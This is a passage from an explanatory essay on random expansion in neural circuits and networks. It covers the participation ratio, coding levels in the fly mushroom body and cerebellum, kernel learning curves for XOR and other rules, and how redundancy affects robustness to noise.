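Litwin-Kumar, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Degrees of Synaptic Connectivity*, express the participation ratio of the expanded layer in terms of the correlations between its units. If all M units have the same variance, it is

D = M / (1 + (M − 1)(m² + v))

where m is the mean of the correlations between pairs of units and v is their variance. The formula follows from the definition of the participation ratio. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to M. Their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries, which is M for the diagonal plus M(M − 1)(m² + v) for the rest. Uncorrelated units give D = M. For the square with each variable copied 100 times, m² + v is 99/199, and the formula gives 200/100 = 2, as before.

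As M grows, D approaches 1/(m² + v). Adding units cannot raise this ceiling, because the correlations come from shared input and new units are as correlated with one another as the old ones. With N independent inputs, the summed inputs of two random units typically have a correlation of about ±1/√N, and part of this correlation remains after thresholding. When N is large, the ceiling is about 8.5N for a coding level of 0.1, meaning that a typical input activates 10% of units.

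A calculation for a layer like the fly's shows how D approaches its ceiling. It assumes 50 independent inputs with bell-shaped activity, seven equal positive weights per unit, a coding level of 0.1, and inhibition that cancels the average drive.

| Units in the expanded layer | Expansion ratio (M/N) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 44 |
| 500 | 10 | 205 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 295 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 324 |
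| Unlimited | – | 346 |

The layer's dimensionality reaches 59% of its ceiling at an expansion ratio of 10 and 88% at a ratio of 50, so further expansion adds little. The fly's ratio is 40 and the cerebellum's is about 30. Real odour responses are correlated, which lowers these percentages.

The rank, on which Cover's theorem depends, can keep growing with M. But the additional directions carry little variance, so modest noise hides them.

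Inhibition matters because it lowers the mean correlation m. When all input weights are positive, any input that two units share pushes them to respond together. Without inhibition, the mean correlation in the 2,000-unit example is 0.06, and the participation ratio falls from 295 to about 144. In the fly, a single inhibitory neuron called APL collects the output of the Kenyon cells and suppresses all but about the most active 5%.

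### Why a few inputs per unit are enough

A unit with a single input only copies it, so a layer of such units has no more dimensions than its inputs. Giving each unit more inputs raises dimensionality quickly at first, but there is little left to gain after four to seven. If two units each have K equal inputs and share one, their summed inputs have a correlation of 1/K. At a coding level of 0.1, the threshold reduces a correlation of 1/2 to 0.25, 1/4 to 0.10 and 1/7 to 0.055. These output correlations are 50%, 41% and 38% of the input correlations, and the percentage never falls much below a third.

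Each additional input also costs a connection. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues asked how a circuit should divide a fixed number of connections between more units and more inputs per unit. They found that the dimension peaks close to the numbers that anatomists count, four for granule cells and about seven for Kenyon cells. The simplified calculation above gives a similar answer for the cerebellum's 7,000 inputs and 836,000 connections:

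| Inputs per unit | Units the connections allow | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 836,000 | 6,900 |
| 2 | 418,000 | 26,000 |
| 4 | 209,000 | 34,000 |
| 7 | 119,000 | 34,000 |
| 20 | 41,800 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 8,360 | 7,300 |

The peak is broad, so the theory explains why granule cells have about four inputs rather than one or a hundred, but it can hardly explain why they have four rather than six. Litwin-Kumar and colleagues also found that dense wiring becomes better once supervised learning adjusts the input weights.

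Wiring diagrams made with electron microscopes partly support the assumptions. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* reports an average of 5.6 claws, the structures that grip an incoming fibre, on each Kenyon cell. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* finds that one type of Kenyon cell receives input from fewer odour channels in one fly than in another. Parnas and colleagues describe the wiring as mostly random but biased. Some channels have more connections than expected by chance, and certain food-related channels tend to connect to the same Kenyon cells.

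Locusts are an exception to sparse wiring. According to *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System*, each of the locust's roughly 50,000 Kenyon cells samples nearly half of the available input neurons, which maximises the difference between the inputs to any two cells. A theory that assumes limited wiring does not predict this, unless the locust's connections use few resources or its circuit serves another purpose. Two cells that each sample half of the input neurons have about half of their inputs in common, so dense excitatory wiring needs strong inhibition to keep the cells from responding together.

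### What expansion does to noise

Some of the noise in the expanded layer comes from the inputs, and the threshold magnifies it. Babadi and Sompolinsky (2014), in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations*, analysed clustered inputs, where each cluster represents one stimulus and the spread within it represents noise. They found that expansion through random weights amplifies this spread, and does so more as the code becomes sparser.

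The cause is the units whose summed input lies close to the threshold. A small change in the input shifts every unit's sum slightly, and the units near the threshold switch on or off completely. Suppose the difference between two patterns is measured as 1 minus their correlation, so that identical patterns score 0 and unrelated ones score 1. At a coding level of 0.1, an input difference of 0.01 becomes an output difference of 0.11. Larger differences grow by a smaller factor:

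| | Two noisy versions of one input | Two inputs that are half alike |
|---|---|---|
| Input layer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Expanded layer, coding level 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Expanded layer, coding level 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Expanded layer, coding level 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

(These values hold for a large layer with random weights and binary units.)

Expansion pushes different inputs apart, but it pushes noisy copies of the same input apart by a larger factor. The two different inputs are five times as far apart as the two noisy versions in the input layer, but only about twice as far apart in the expanded layer. Expansion therefore helps by letting a linear readout implement more rules, but it also makes the readout less robust to noise.

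Babadi and Sompolinsky found that the low dimensionality of the input layer also limits the benefit of expansion, because it creates overlaps between the expanded patterns of different stimuli. Two unrelated patterns across 50 inputs have a chance correlation of around 0.14. At a coding level of 0.1, about a third of this correlation (0.05) remains in the expanded layer, however many units it has. Independent patterns across 2,000 units would have chance correlations of only 0.02. What a readout learns about one stimulus therefore affects its response to others more than the size of the layer would suggest.

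The effects of random projections on dimensionality and noise both depend on a single function, which converts the similarity of two inputs into the similarity of their expanded patterns. *Online gas classification at the edge* (2026) applies random expansion to signals from a gas-sensor array, treats this function as a kernel, and controls its shape through the number of active units. The kernel also determines which rules a readout learns quickly.

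### How sparse the expanded code should be

Barak, Rigotti and Fusi (2013), in *The Sparseness of Mixed Selectivity Neurons Controls the Generalization–Discrimination Trade-Off*, studied which coding level best balances these effects. Their units receive random connections from two sources, such as a stimulus and its context. A readout must respond differently to similar combinations of the two, which they call discrimination, and consistently to noisy versions of the same combination, which they call generalisation. Generalisation here is to new trials, not to new conditions.

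Two combinations with the same stimulus and different contexts have half of their input in common, like the half-alike inputs in the table. For each coding level, the table gives the share of the layer's variance that is specific to a combination, beyond what stimulus and context contribute separately. A layer without thresholds has no such variance. The share rises from 33% at a coding level of 0.5 to 50% at 0.1 and 76% at 0.01, which favours sparse codes. But over the same levels, the correlation between two noisy versions of the same combination falls from 0.71 to 0.65 to 0.54, which favours dense codes. Very sparse codes also leave few active units for a readout to average over. In a layer of 200 units, a coding level of 0.01 means two active units per input.

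Barak and colleagues found that the best coding level was close to 0.1 in all the realistic situations they analysed. The result applies to units with random input weights, to noisy inputs and to readouts that must distinguish combinations of two sources. They also found that the exact optimum depends on the task, and tasks with smoother rules can favour denser codes.

The fly's code is near this value. Parnas and colleagues cite an experiment in which odours activated 59% of the neurons that feed the mushroom body but only 6% of Kenyon cells. In other measurements, 5 to 10% of Kenyon cells respond reliably to a given odour and about 20% respond on some presentations. As expected, flies whose Kenyon cells lack inhibition from APL, and therefore respond less sparsely, are worse at learning to tell similar odours apart, as are flies whose Kenyon cells have extra inputs. Both changes make the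 code less sparse, so these experiments test only the dense side of the optimum.

Parnas and colleagues argue against extremely sparse coding mainly through reasoning and models. If a single Kenyon cell represented each odour, the fly could encode only about 2,000 odours, and it would miss an odour whenever that odour's cell failed to respond. Overlap between odour representations is also useful, because natural odours are mixtures and the fly benefits from treating similar mixtures alike. They add that, in some circumstances, how rarely each Kenyon cell responds predicts memory better than dimensionality does.

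### What learned input weights change

Babadi and Sompolinsky's objection applies to random weights. They also find that if the input synapses encode the cluster structure of the inputs, a highly sparse expanded code reduces both the noise within each cluster and the excess overlap between clusters.

One way to build such weights is to assign each cluster its own random sparse pattern in the larger layer, and to strengthen the connections between the inputs active at the cluster's centre and the units in its pattern. A noisy input then drives the units in its cluster's pattern and leaves the others below threshold. With 1,000 inputs, 200 clusters, a coding level of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9 between the noisy input and its cluster's centre, these weights leave about 0.04% of units in the wrong state if the threshold is midway between the two groups of units. With random weights, about 6%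 of units differ between the noisy input and the centre.

When the weights store the input clusters, sparseness reduces the effect of noise, whereas with random weights it increases it. Each stored cluster adds some interference to every unit's summed input. The total variance of that interference is f(1 − f)P/N for P clusters and a coding level f, so sparser patterns interfere less. The benefit is limited because interference grows with the number of clusters, and there is nothing for the weights to encode when the inputs lack clear clusters.

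### Expand-and-sparsify theory

Computer scientists study random expansion under the name "expand-and-sparsify". In the version that Dasgupta and Tosh analyse, d inputs feed m units through random weights, and the k units with the largest weighted sums become 1 while the rest become 0. Each unit responds only to inputs that lie near its weight vector. To approximate a function f of the input, a readout can give each unit a weight equal to the average value of f over the inputs that activate it, and then average the weights of the active units. The readout can learn these weights with a simple rule based on the coincidence of unit activity and target value.

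Dasgupta and Tosh prove that, with enough units, this readout comes arbitrarily close to any continuous function. If f changes by at most λ per unit of distance and k is large enough, the error is at most

c λ (4k/m)^(1/(d−1))

where c depends only on d. The exponent makes the guarantee weak when there are many inputs. For fixed k, halving the bound requires four times as many units for three inputs, and 2⁴⁹ times as many, over 500 trillion, for the fly's 50. The theorem shows that random expansion can represent any smooth rule, but it cannot explain how a fly manages with 2,000 cells.

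Sensory inputs usually have low intrinsic dimensionality, meaning they vary in far fewer ways than they have channels. Dasgupta and Tosh show that the number of channels can still matter when units compete for the k active places. In their example, the inputs lie on a circle in a d-dimensional space. Most random weight vectors point far away from the circle, so those units never win. For k = 1, only about m^(1/(d−1)) of the m units are ever active.

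If each unit has its own threshold, set so that it responds to a fraction k/m of the inputs, every unit takes part and the required size depends mainly on the intrinsic dimensionality. Kenyon cells may do something similar. Parnas and colleagues report that Kenyon cells with more inputs have fewer synaptic sites per input, which would even out how often different cells respond.

More recently, *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* (Sinha and Tosh) showed that a linear readout of the same code can estimate how common each kind of input is, with an error that shrinks as fast as any method can guarantee. *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (Asghari, Ram and Sinha, 2026) tested such codes at practical sizes, comparing random weights with weights trained together with the readout on 73 classification and 48 regression tasks. At most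 10% of units were active, and the layers were 1 to 256 times as wide as the input.

On the classification tasks, training the input weights raised accuracy by a median of 3.4 percentage points when the layer was as wide as the input, 1.0 point when it was 16 times as wide and 0.3 points at 64 times. At 256 times, the gain was 0.13 points and no longer statistically significant. Widening a random layer can thus make up for most of the benefit of training its input weights, although overall accuracy on these tasks does not isolate the effect of noise.

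Asghari and colleagues also tested weight vectors copied from training examples. Dasgupta and Tosh had proved better guarantees for weights that follow the distribution of the data, but in the experiments the copied weights scored 0.65 to 1.68 points lower than trained ones at every width. Asghari and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of distinct examples, which leaves wide layers with many duplicate units.

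Sparseness also reduced performance less in wider layers. Trained sparse layers at least twice as wide as the input came within 0.7 points of equally wide layers with no limit on active units. With only 1% of units active, performance fell by 2.4 points at 4 times the input width and by 0.35 points at 256 times.

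## Which new rules are learned quickly from random features

The argument for random expansion is that, with enough random units, a linear readout can implement any rule over the conditions. The weights into the expanded layer stay fixed, so learning a new rule means changing only the readout's weights. This is an easy optimisation problem, so the network learns new rules quickly.

A readout can learn a rule "quickly" by needing few weight updates (learning speed) or few distinct labelled examples (sample efficiency). These differ because a readout can be updated many times on the same example. The argument for random expansion supports learning in few updates but not, in general, learning from few examples. For some simple rules, random features need far more examples than a network that trains all its weights.

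### What the argument establishes

Every rule is separable when the list of conditions is limited, as with the 24 in the monkey experiment, but not when inputs vary freely. Fifty on-or-off inputs have 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, about a million billion, while a linear readout has a capacity of two conditions per weight. Even a readout from all 209,000 granule cells that serve one output neuron could implement arbitrary rules over only about 418,000 patterns. Noise, which expansion magnifies, lowers that number further.

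Optimising the readout is easy for any fixed layer. The readout's output is a weighted sum, so its average squared error is a convex, bowl-shaped function of the readout weights. Small downhill steps always lead to the lowest error because there are no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Training the weights into the layer as well removes this guarantee.

But a bowl can be steep in one direction and nearly flat in another. Take the four coloured shapes again, with units for shape (a), colour (b) and their product (a × b). Suppose the readout starts with zero weights, and each update changes every weight by half the average, over the four conditions, of the remaining error times the unit's activity. The error then halves with every update and falls below 1% after seven updates for any balanced rule, including XOR. If the product unit responds half as strongly, the shape rule still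 takes seven updates, but the error on XOR shrinks by only an eighth each time and takes 35 updates to fall below 1%. The four labelled examples are the same in both cases, but XOR is learned more slowly in the second because the product accounts for less of the layer's variance.

Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, give an equation for very wide networks in which each component of the error decays exponentially during training, at a rate set by the variance of the network's features along that component. A readout from a random expansion can therefore learn a rule in few updates if the rule does not depend on directions with little variance.

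To learn an arbitrary rule over a list of conditions, a learner must see every condition at least once, whatever code it uses. Sample efficiency therefore hardly matters for such rules, and random expansion is no disadvantage. The number of examples matters when the rule has some structure and the learner must respond to inputs it has never seen.

### Random features as a fixed measure of similarity

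A readout's response to a new input depends on which earlier inputs the layer represents similarly. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) used this connection to speed up kernel machines. A kernel machine computes its output for a new input by adding up the input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight. The similarity function is called the kernel. Exact kernel machines were slow on large datasets because they used the similarities between all pairs of training examples.

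Rahimi and Recht replaced the kernel with random features and a linear readout. In one version, each feature is the cosine of the input's projection onto a random line. Multiplying two inputs' features and averaging over many random lines approximates the kernel's value for those inputs. With 1,000 random lines, the chance that the average is wrong by 0.1 or more for a given pair is at most 1.3%.

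Random features saved computing time. On a forest-cover dataset with 522,000 examples, a version using random grids instead of cosines trained in 25 minutes and had an error rate of 2.2%. An exact kernel machine had the same error rate but took 44 hours. Random features did not reduce the need for examples, and doubling the dataset still cut the test error by up to 40%. The choice of similarity function also mattered, as the cosine version had an error rate of 11.6% on the same data.

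A large layer of random threshold units works the same way. Its kernel is the overlap between the activity patterns of two inputs, and a trained readout's answer to a new input is

f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + α₂K(x₂, x) + … + α_P K(x_P, x)

where x₁ to x_P are the training examples, K is the kernel and the α's are numbers found in training. Random weights treat all inputs alike, so K depends only on how similar two patterns are overall. If the correct answer depends on two of 50 inputs, changing one of those two alters the similarity exactly as much as changing one of the 48 irrelevant inputs. Training the readout cannot correct this because it leaves K unchanged.

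### The order in which rules are learned

Every kernel has a set of eigenfunctions, which are basic rules from which all the rules it can learn are built. Each has an eigenvalue, the amount of the layer's variance that goes to it. They are the counterparts of the principal components and their variances. Bordelon and colleagues found that each additional example reduces the error proportionally more for eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, express this as a formula. With correct labels, the share of an eigenfunction's error that remains after P examples is proportional to

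1 / (1 + Pη/κ)²

where η is its eigenvalue and κ is a number that all eigenfunctions share and that falls slowly as P grows. The readout starts to learn an eigenfunction well when P is around κ/η, so halving an eigenvalue roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

The number of examples needed to learn a rule therefore depends on which eigenfunctions make up the rule. Canatar and colleagues measure the share of the rule that lies in the top eigenfunctions, and call it task-model alignment. They compared telling handwritten 0s from 1s with telling 8s from 9s. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar on both sets of images, so the dimensionality was about the same. But the rule for 0 and 1 lay mostly in the top eigenfunctions, and its error fell faster as examples were added, which dimensionality alone would not have predicted.

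### An XOR hidden among 50 inputs

When each input is +1 or −1, the eigenfunctions of a random layer are the products of inputs. With 50 inputs, there are 50 single inputs, 1,225 products of two and 19,600 products of three. All products of two inputs have the same eigenvalue by symmetry. A rule that depends on one input is a single-input eigenfunction, and an XOR of two inputs is one of the 1,225 products of two.

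At a coding level of 0.1, single inputs receive 34% of the variance of a large random layer, and products of two receive 28%. The totals are similar, but the second is spread over many more functions, so each product has an eigenvalue 30 times smaller than each single input. Putting these values into the formula of Canatar and colleagues gives the share of wrong answers on new inputs:

| Labelled examples | Rule on one input | XOR of two inputs |
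|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 48% |
| 200 | under 0.1% | 44% |
| 500 | under 0.1% | 32% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | 17% |
| 2,500 | under 0.1% | 0.5% |

(The calculation assumes a very large layer of binary units, correct labels and a readout that fits all its training examples.)

Learning a rule on one input takes on the order of 50 examples, and learning the XOR takes on the order of 50², or 2,500. Training longer on the same 200 examples would not help, because the values in the table are for completed training.

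Bordelon and colleagues saw the same steps in simulations. With 20 inputs and a bell-shaped kernel, the error dropped sharply near 20 examples and again near 210, the numbers of degree-one and degree-two functions in that setting.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved a general version in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, for d inputs spread evenly over a sphere. When the number of examples is far above d^ℓ but far below d^(ℓ+1), a kernel method of this kind can fit at most a polynomial of degree ℓ. With unlimited examples, the same limits apply to the number of random units. In their simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, random features did no better on a simple quadratic function than giving the same answer every time.

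Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, extended the result to inputs of +1 and −1, and to cases where examples and units are both limited. The error depends on whichever is smaller, the number of examples or the number of units. Once a layer has many more units than there are examples, adding units does not change the error. A layer of 500 random units will do badly on the XOR however many examples it gets.

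A learner that knew in advance that the answer was the XOR of two inputs could check all 1,225 pairs against 20 examples. A wrong pair fits all 20 with a probability of about one in a million, so the right pair would almost certainly be the only one left. Random features need more than a hundred times as many examples because their similarity function gives all 1,225 pairs equal weight.

### Networks that learn which inputs matter

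A network can reduce the number of examples by training its input weights as well. Four units that respond in proportion to any input above zero, known as ReLU units, are enough to compute the XOR of inputs x₁ and x₂:

y = ½(|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

Each absolute value takes two units, one for each sign. The other 48 inputs get zero weight and no longer affect the answer.

Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters*, proved that a trained network can need far fewer examples than a fixed kernel. Their task has d inputs. The answer is +1 if the first is nonzero and −1 if the second is, and the other d − 2 are random. This is the XOR square rotated by 45 degrees. They compared a small network with the neural tangent kernel, a fixed kernel that describes very wide networks whose weights all train but barely move from their random starting values. With up to d² examples, the kernel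 still got a constant fraction of answers wrong, while the network needed only on the order of d examples. The comparison assumes that training finds the network's best weights under a penalty on large weights, and their proof that training can do this covers only infinitely wide networks.

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) removed that assumption. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, updates the weights on small batches of examples. Glasgow proved that ordinary SGD on both layers of a ReLU network learns the XOR of two of the d inputs from about d examples times a power of log d.

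In this proof, the weights start small and random, so by chance a few units align slightly with x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂. Training makes the useful part of their weights grow exponentially. Their output weights grow too, so a small fraction of units can come to dominate the network. This takes a number of updates proportional to log d divided by the step size. Learning is slow at first because a randomly initialised network lies near a saddle point, where the error surface is almost flat. In an XOR, neither input alone gives any information about the answer, so the gradient towards useful weights is weak. Learning features takes fewer examples than training only the readout, but the optimisation is harder because the problem is no longer convex.

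The theorem applies as d becomes large and does not guarantee a saving at 50 inputs. The cube of log 50 is about 60, and 50 × 60 is 3,000, which is more than 50² = 2,500. The advantage is clearer when d is in the thousands. Glasgow also notes that any method that treats all directions of the input space alike needs at least about d examples, so ordinary training cannot match the search over pairs.

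*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (2024) refines these results, showing that a network with a fixed number of quadratic units learns the XOR in about log d large updates, again with a number of examples proportional to d. Quadratic units suit this rule particularly well because squaring x₁ − x₂ gives a term in x₁x₂ directly.

The gap also widens for products of more inputs. A fixed random layer needs about 19,600 examples to learn a product of three of the 50 inputs. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) lists a result that SGD learns a product of k of the d inputs from about d^(k−1) examples, or 2,500 in this case. Glasgow points out that the training procedure behind that result uses prior knowledge of the data's coordinate system. In experiments in *A simple mean field model of feature learning*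 (2025), the error of trained networks on such products dropped abruptly at a critical number of examples, and moderate noise during training lowered that number.

These proofs use clean, simplified data, and the saving can disappear when the data change. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) added a third input that agrees with the correct answer on almost all training examples. The network learned this shortcut first and exponentially fast, and it suppressed the XOR. When trained on a number of examples that would be enough to learn the XOR alone, the network was almost always right when the shortcut agreed with the answer and almost always wrong when it did not.

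The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink as the number of inputs grows. When the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR too, though it keeps the shortcut. Fixed random features also favour the shortcut, because a single input is an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue. Learning features reduces the number of examples needed to learn the XOR, but it does not remove the preference for easier rules that nearly fit.

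### Smooth and random tasks in cerebellum-like networks

When examples are limited, the best random layer is the one whose similarity function suits the task. *Task-dependent optimal representations for cerebellar learning* (Xie, Muscinelli and colleagues, 2023) tested this by varying the coding level.

In Xie and colleagues' model, a small number of task variables drive the input layer of a random expansion with one readout. Raising the units' threshold makes the code sparser and higher-dimensional. In most simulations, they calculated the best readout weights for the training examples directly, so their results measure sample efficiency rather than learning speed.

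The tasks came from two families. In random categorisation, each of 1,000 random patterns over 50 variables belongs to one of two arbitrary categories, and the test uses noisy versions of the same patterns. In smooth tasks, the readout must reproduce a continuous function of three variables from 30 examples, and the test uses new points. A length scale sets how gradually the function changes.

For random categories, the best coding level stayed below 0.1 regardless of the number of patterns, the noise or the number of variables. For smooth functions it was higher, and it increased the more gradually the function changed.

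The kernel account explains the difference. The similarity function of a sparse layer drops steeply as inputs move apart, so what the readout learns about one input hardly affects its answer to another. This works best when neighbouring inputs have unrelated answers. A dense code puts more of its variance into simple, slowly varying functions, so the readout needs fewer examples to learn a smooth function, even though the code's dimensionality is lower. For the binary units in the XOR calculation, the single inputs receive 64% of the variance at a coding level of 0.5, 34% at 0.1 and 7% at 0.01.

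Xie and colleagues then simulated four tasks of real cerebellum-like circuits:

| Task | Training patterns | Best coding level |
|---|---|---|
| Fly: sort odours into good and bad | 100 | Below 0.1 |
| Arm with two joints: predict where the hand will be 0.2 seconds later | 100 | Much higher than for random categories |
| Electric fish: cancel the signal that its own discharge causes | 640 | Gains level off at a fairly high level |
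| Eye reflex: compensate for head movement | 30 | Good over a wide range |

The fly result matches the sparse responses of real Kenyon cells. For the fish, the coding level estimated from the cells' physical properties was near the point where further gains became small. These matches suggest that brains adjust the coding level to the task, but other physiological differences between the circuits could also produce them.

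Interventions so far have tested only the effects of denser activity. Besides the fly experiments, Xie and colleagues cite a study in mice in which blocking inhibition made granule cell activity denser and impaired a learned eye-blink response. The theory also predicts that making activity sparser would impair smooth movement, but they cite no test of this.

They also trained the readout with a more realistic rule, which updates the weights after each pattern in proportion to the error. The best coding level still depended on the task. The simulation went through 30 patterns 20,000 times, making 600,000 updates, so learning from few examples can still take many updates.

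The benefits of random expansion also depend on how the input layer encodes the task variables. With few connections per expansion unit, performance fell sharply when each input neuron encoded only one variable, because many expansion units then received nearly the same signals. Performance recovered when every input neuron responded to a mixture of variables.

### When to use random expansion

Random expansion is the right choice when the rules have no structure, the conditions are few and recur, noise is low and there is little time to retrain. Some laboratory tasks are like this, such as the experiments Ostojic and Fusi describe with unfamiliar fractal images, where each image is its own condition and its correct response has to be learned separately.

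Random expansion also makes sense when nothing is known about the task in advance and the layer is small. *Cerebellum as a kernel machine* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared random projections with layers whose units were tuned to selected input patterns. The tuned layers usually classified better, but with only five units and half of the inputs irrelevant, random projection came a close second overall.

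Random features are the wrong choice when the answer depends on a combination of a few of many inputs, labelled examples are scarce and the learner must respond correctly to inputs it has not seen. Training the features is then worth the extra optimisation. If labelled examples are plentiful, a large enough random layer can still learn a rule such as XOR, and the short training time may be worth the extra examples. Random features are unnecessary for a rule that is linear in the inputs, since a readout connected directly to the inputs can learn it with fewer weights.

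## Redundant low-dimensional codes and robustness to noise

A low-dimensional redundant code lets a readout learn fewer rules than random expansion does, but it is more robust to input noise, which random expansion amplifies.

A code is redundant when it has more units than its noise-free activity has dimensions. If the activity of N units spans D dimensions, there are on average N/D units per dimension. The square with 100 copies of each unit has 100 units per dimension. A redundant code can also be high-dimensional. Copying each of the tetrahedron's three units 100 times keeps all 16 rules available. Redundancy and high dimensionality compete only when the number of units or their activity is limited.

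### Averaging over copies

Suppose that N units carry one variable s, which is +1 or −1. Each unit's activity is s plus noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the noise is independent from unit to unit. A readout that adds up the units receives a signal of N × s. Variances of independent noise add, so the summed noise has a variance of Nσ² and a standard deviation of σ√N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

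N / (σ√N) = √N / σ

If the noise follows a bell curve, the readout gets the sign of s wrong with probability Q(√N/σ), where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. With noise three times as large as the signal (σ = 3):

| Units | Signal-to-noise ratio | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 25 | 1.67 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0.04% |

Doubling the ratio takes four times as many units.

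Equal weights are best only if all units are equally noisy. Suppose two units carry the same signal of 1, with independent noise of standard deviations 1 and 3. Adding them gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 2/√10 = 0.63, which is worse than using the first unit alone. The best weights are proportional to each unit's signal divided by its noise variance, here 9 to 1, and they give a ratio of 1.05. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) derives the general form of this rule for recurrent networks. It also shows that when the weights start small, the components along noisier directions grow more slowly, so the network comes to rely on the less noisy ones.

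Trained networks contain considerable redundancy. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added random noise to the activity inside image-recognition networks, then searched for an image that would evoke the noisy pattern. In the lower and middle layers of VGG19, the recovered image had a correlation above 0.9 with the original image even when noise had lowered the correlation between the noisy and original activity to 0.3. This shows that the information survives the noise, but not that a single downstream unit could use it, because the search is a far more powerful decoder than a linear readout.

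### Noise that copying cannot remove

The √N rule depends on the noise being independent. If the noise in every pair of units has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The second term shrinks as units are added, but the first does not. With σ = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the error rate with a hundred units is 16%, compared with 0.04% if their noise were independent, and adding more units can only lower it to 15%. Correlated units never do better than 1/ρ independent ones, or ten in this case.

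This limit applies when the shared noise pushes the units in the same direction as the signal does. If half of the units become more active for triangles and the other half for circles, a readout that subtracts one half from the other cancels noise that raises all of them equally. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, mention a general version, the sign rule, under which the best noise correlations have the opposite sign to the signal correlations.

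Noise in the input is harder to remove because every copy contains it. If s arrives with noise of standard deviation 0.5, averaging any number of copies gives s plus that same noise, so the readout's error rate is at least 2.3%.

### Eight conditions with the same total activity

A fair comparison between codes must hold the total activity E fixed, where E is the squared signal summed over all units. Copying a signal across neurons does not improve the readout if E stays the same. For example, a neuron that fires ten spikes and a pair that fire about seven each have the same E, since 10² ≈ 7² + 7², and a readout separates their signals equally well. Copying helps because each neuron's firing is limited, so adding neurons allows a larger E.

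The eight combinations of shape, colour and size can again be encoded by 210 units with signals of +1 or −1, so that E = 210. In a cube code, 70 units carry each variable. In a seven-dimensional code, 30 units carry each variable and 30 carry each of the four products of these variables. This places the eight patterns equally far apart, an arrangement called a simplex.

A rule's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest pattern. On the cube, each pattern has coordinates of ±√(E/3), so a boundary that separates triangles from circles has a margin of √(E/3). For a majority rule, such as "at least two of triangle, blue and large", the boundary cuts diagonally and the margin falls to √(E/9). A linear readout of the cube cannot implement the other 28 balanced rules at all. On the simplex, all 35 have the same margin, √(E/7). With noise of σ = 3 in every unit, the best linear readouts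 make these errors:

| Balanced rules | Margin, cube | Margin, simplex | Errors, cube | Errors, simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 single-variable rules | √(E/3) | √(E/7) | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| 4 majority rules | √(E/9) | √(E/7) | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 28 other rules | none | √(E/7) | not separable | 3.4% |

The low-dimensional code is more robust only for the three rules that match its variables. For these rules, the simplex would need 7/3 as many units to be equally robust. Even on the majority rules, which both codes allow, the cube is slightly less robust. Redundancy therefore helps when the relevant variables are known in advance.

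### Mixed codes that make fewer errors

Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) found in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that nonlinear mixed codes often make orders of magnitude fewer errors than pure codes at equal activity. This seems to contradict the first row of that table.

Johnston and colleagues used stimuli with K features, each with n possible values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to one combination of O feature values. Order 1 is pure selectivity, and at order K every stimulus has its own neuron. They rescaled all codes to the same energy, added independent Gaussian noise of equal size to every neuron, and used a maximum-likelihood decoder. With this noise, the decoder picks the stimulus whose noise-free pattern is nearest to the response. They counted any wrong choice of stimulus as an error.

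For these codes, the squared distance between the two closest patterns, divided by the energy, is 2O/K, where K is the number of features and O is the number each neuron mixes. The ratio therefore rises with mixing. With three features of five values each, and the square root of the energy nine times the standard deviation of the noise in one neuron, the paper's formula gives about one error in 700 for the pure code and one in 80 million for the fully mixed code.

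The cube and the simplex are the pure and fully mixed codes for three two-valued features. Measuring energy as variance around the mean activity, as Johnston and colleagues did in their simulations, gives ratios of 4/3 for the cube and 16/7 for the simplex. The simplex has the larger ratio because changing one feature changes the activity of more units. In the example with 210 units, changing a triangle into a circle changes 70 units in the cube code and 120 in the simplex code, where the three products that involve shape also reverse.

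A linear readout for shape cannot use the extra 90 units. The shape-times-colour units are at +1 for a blue triangle and −1 for a red one, so no fixed weight on them helps to detect triangles. A nearest-pattern decoder can use them because it weighs shape, colour and size together:

| Task | Decoder | Errors, cube | Errors, simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the condition | Nearest pattern | 0.8% | 0.09% |
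| Name the shape | Nearest pattern | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Name the shape | Linear readout | 0.3% | 3.4% |

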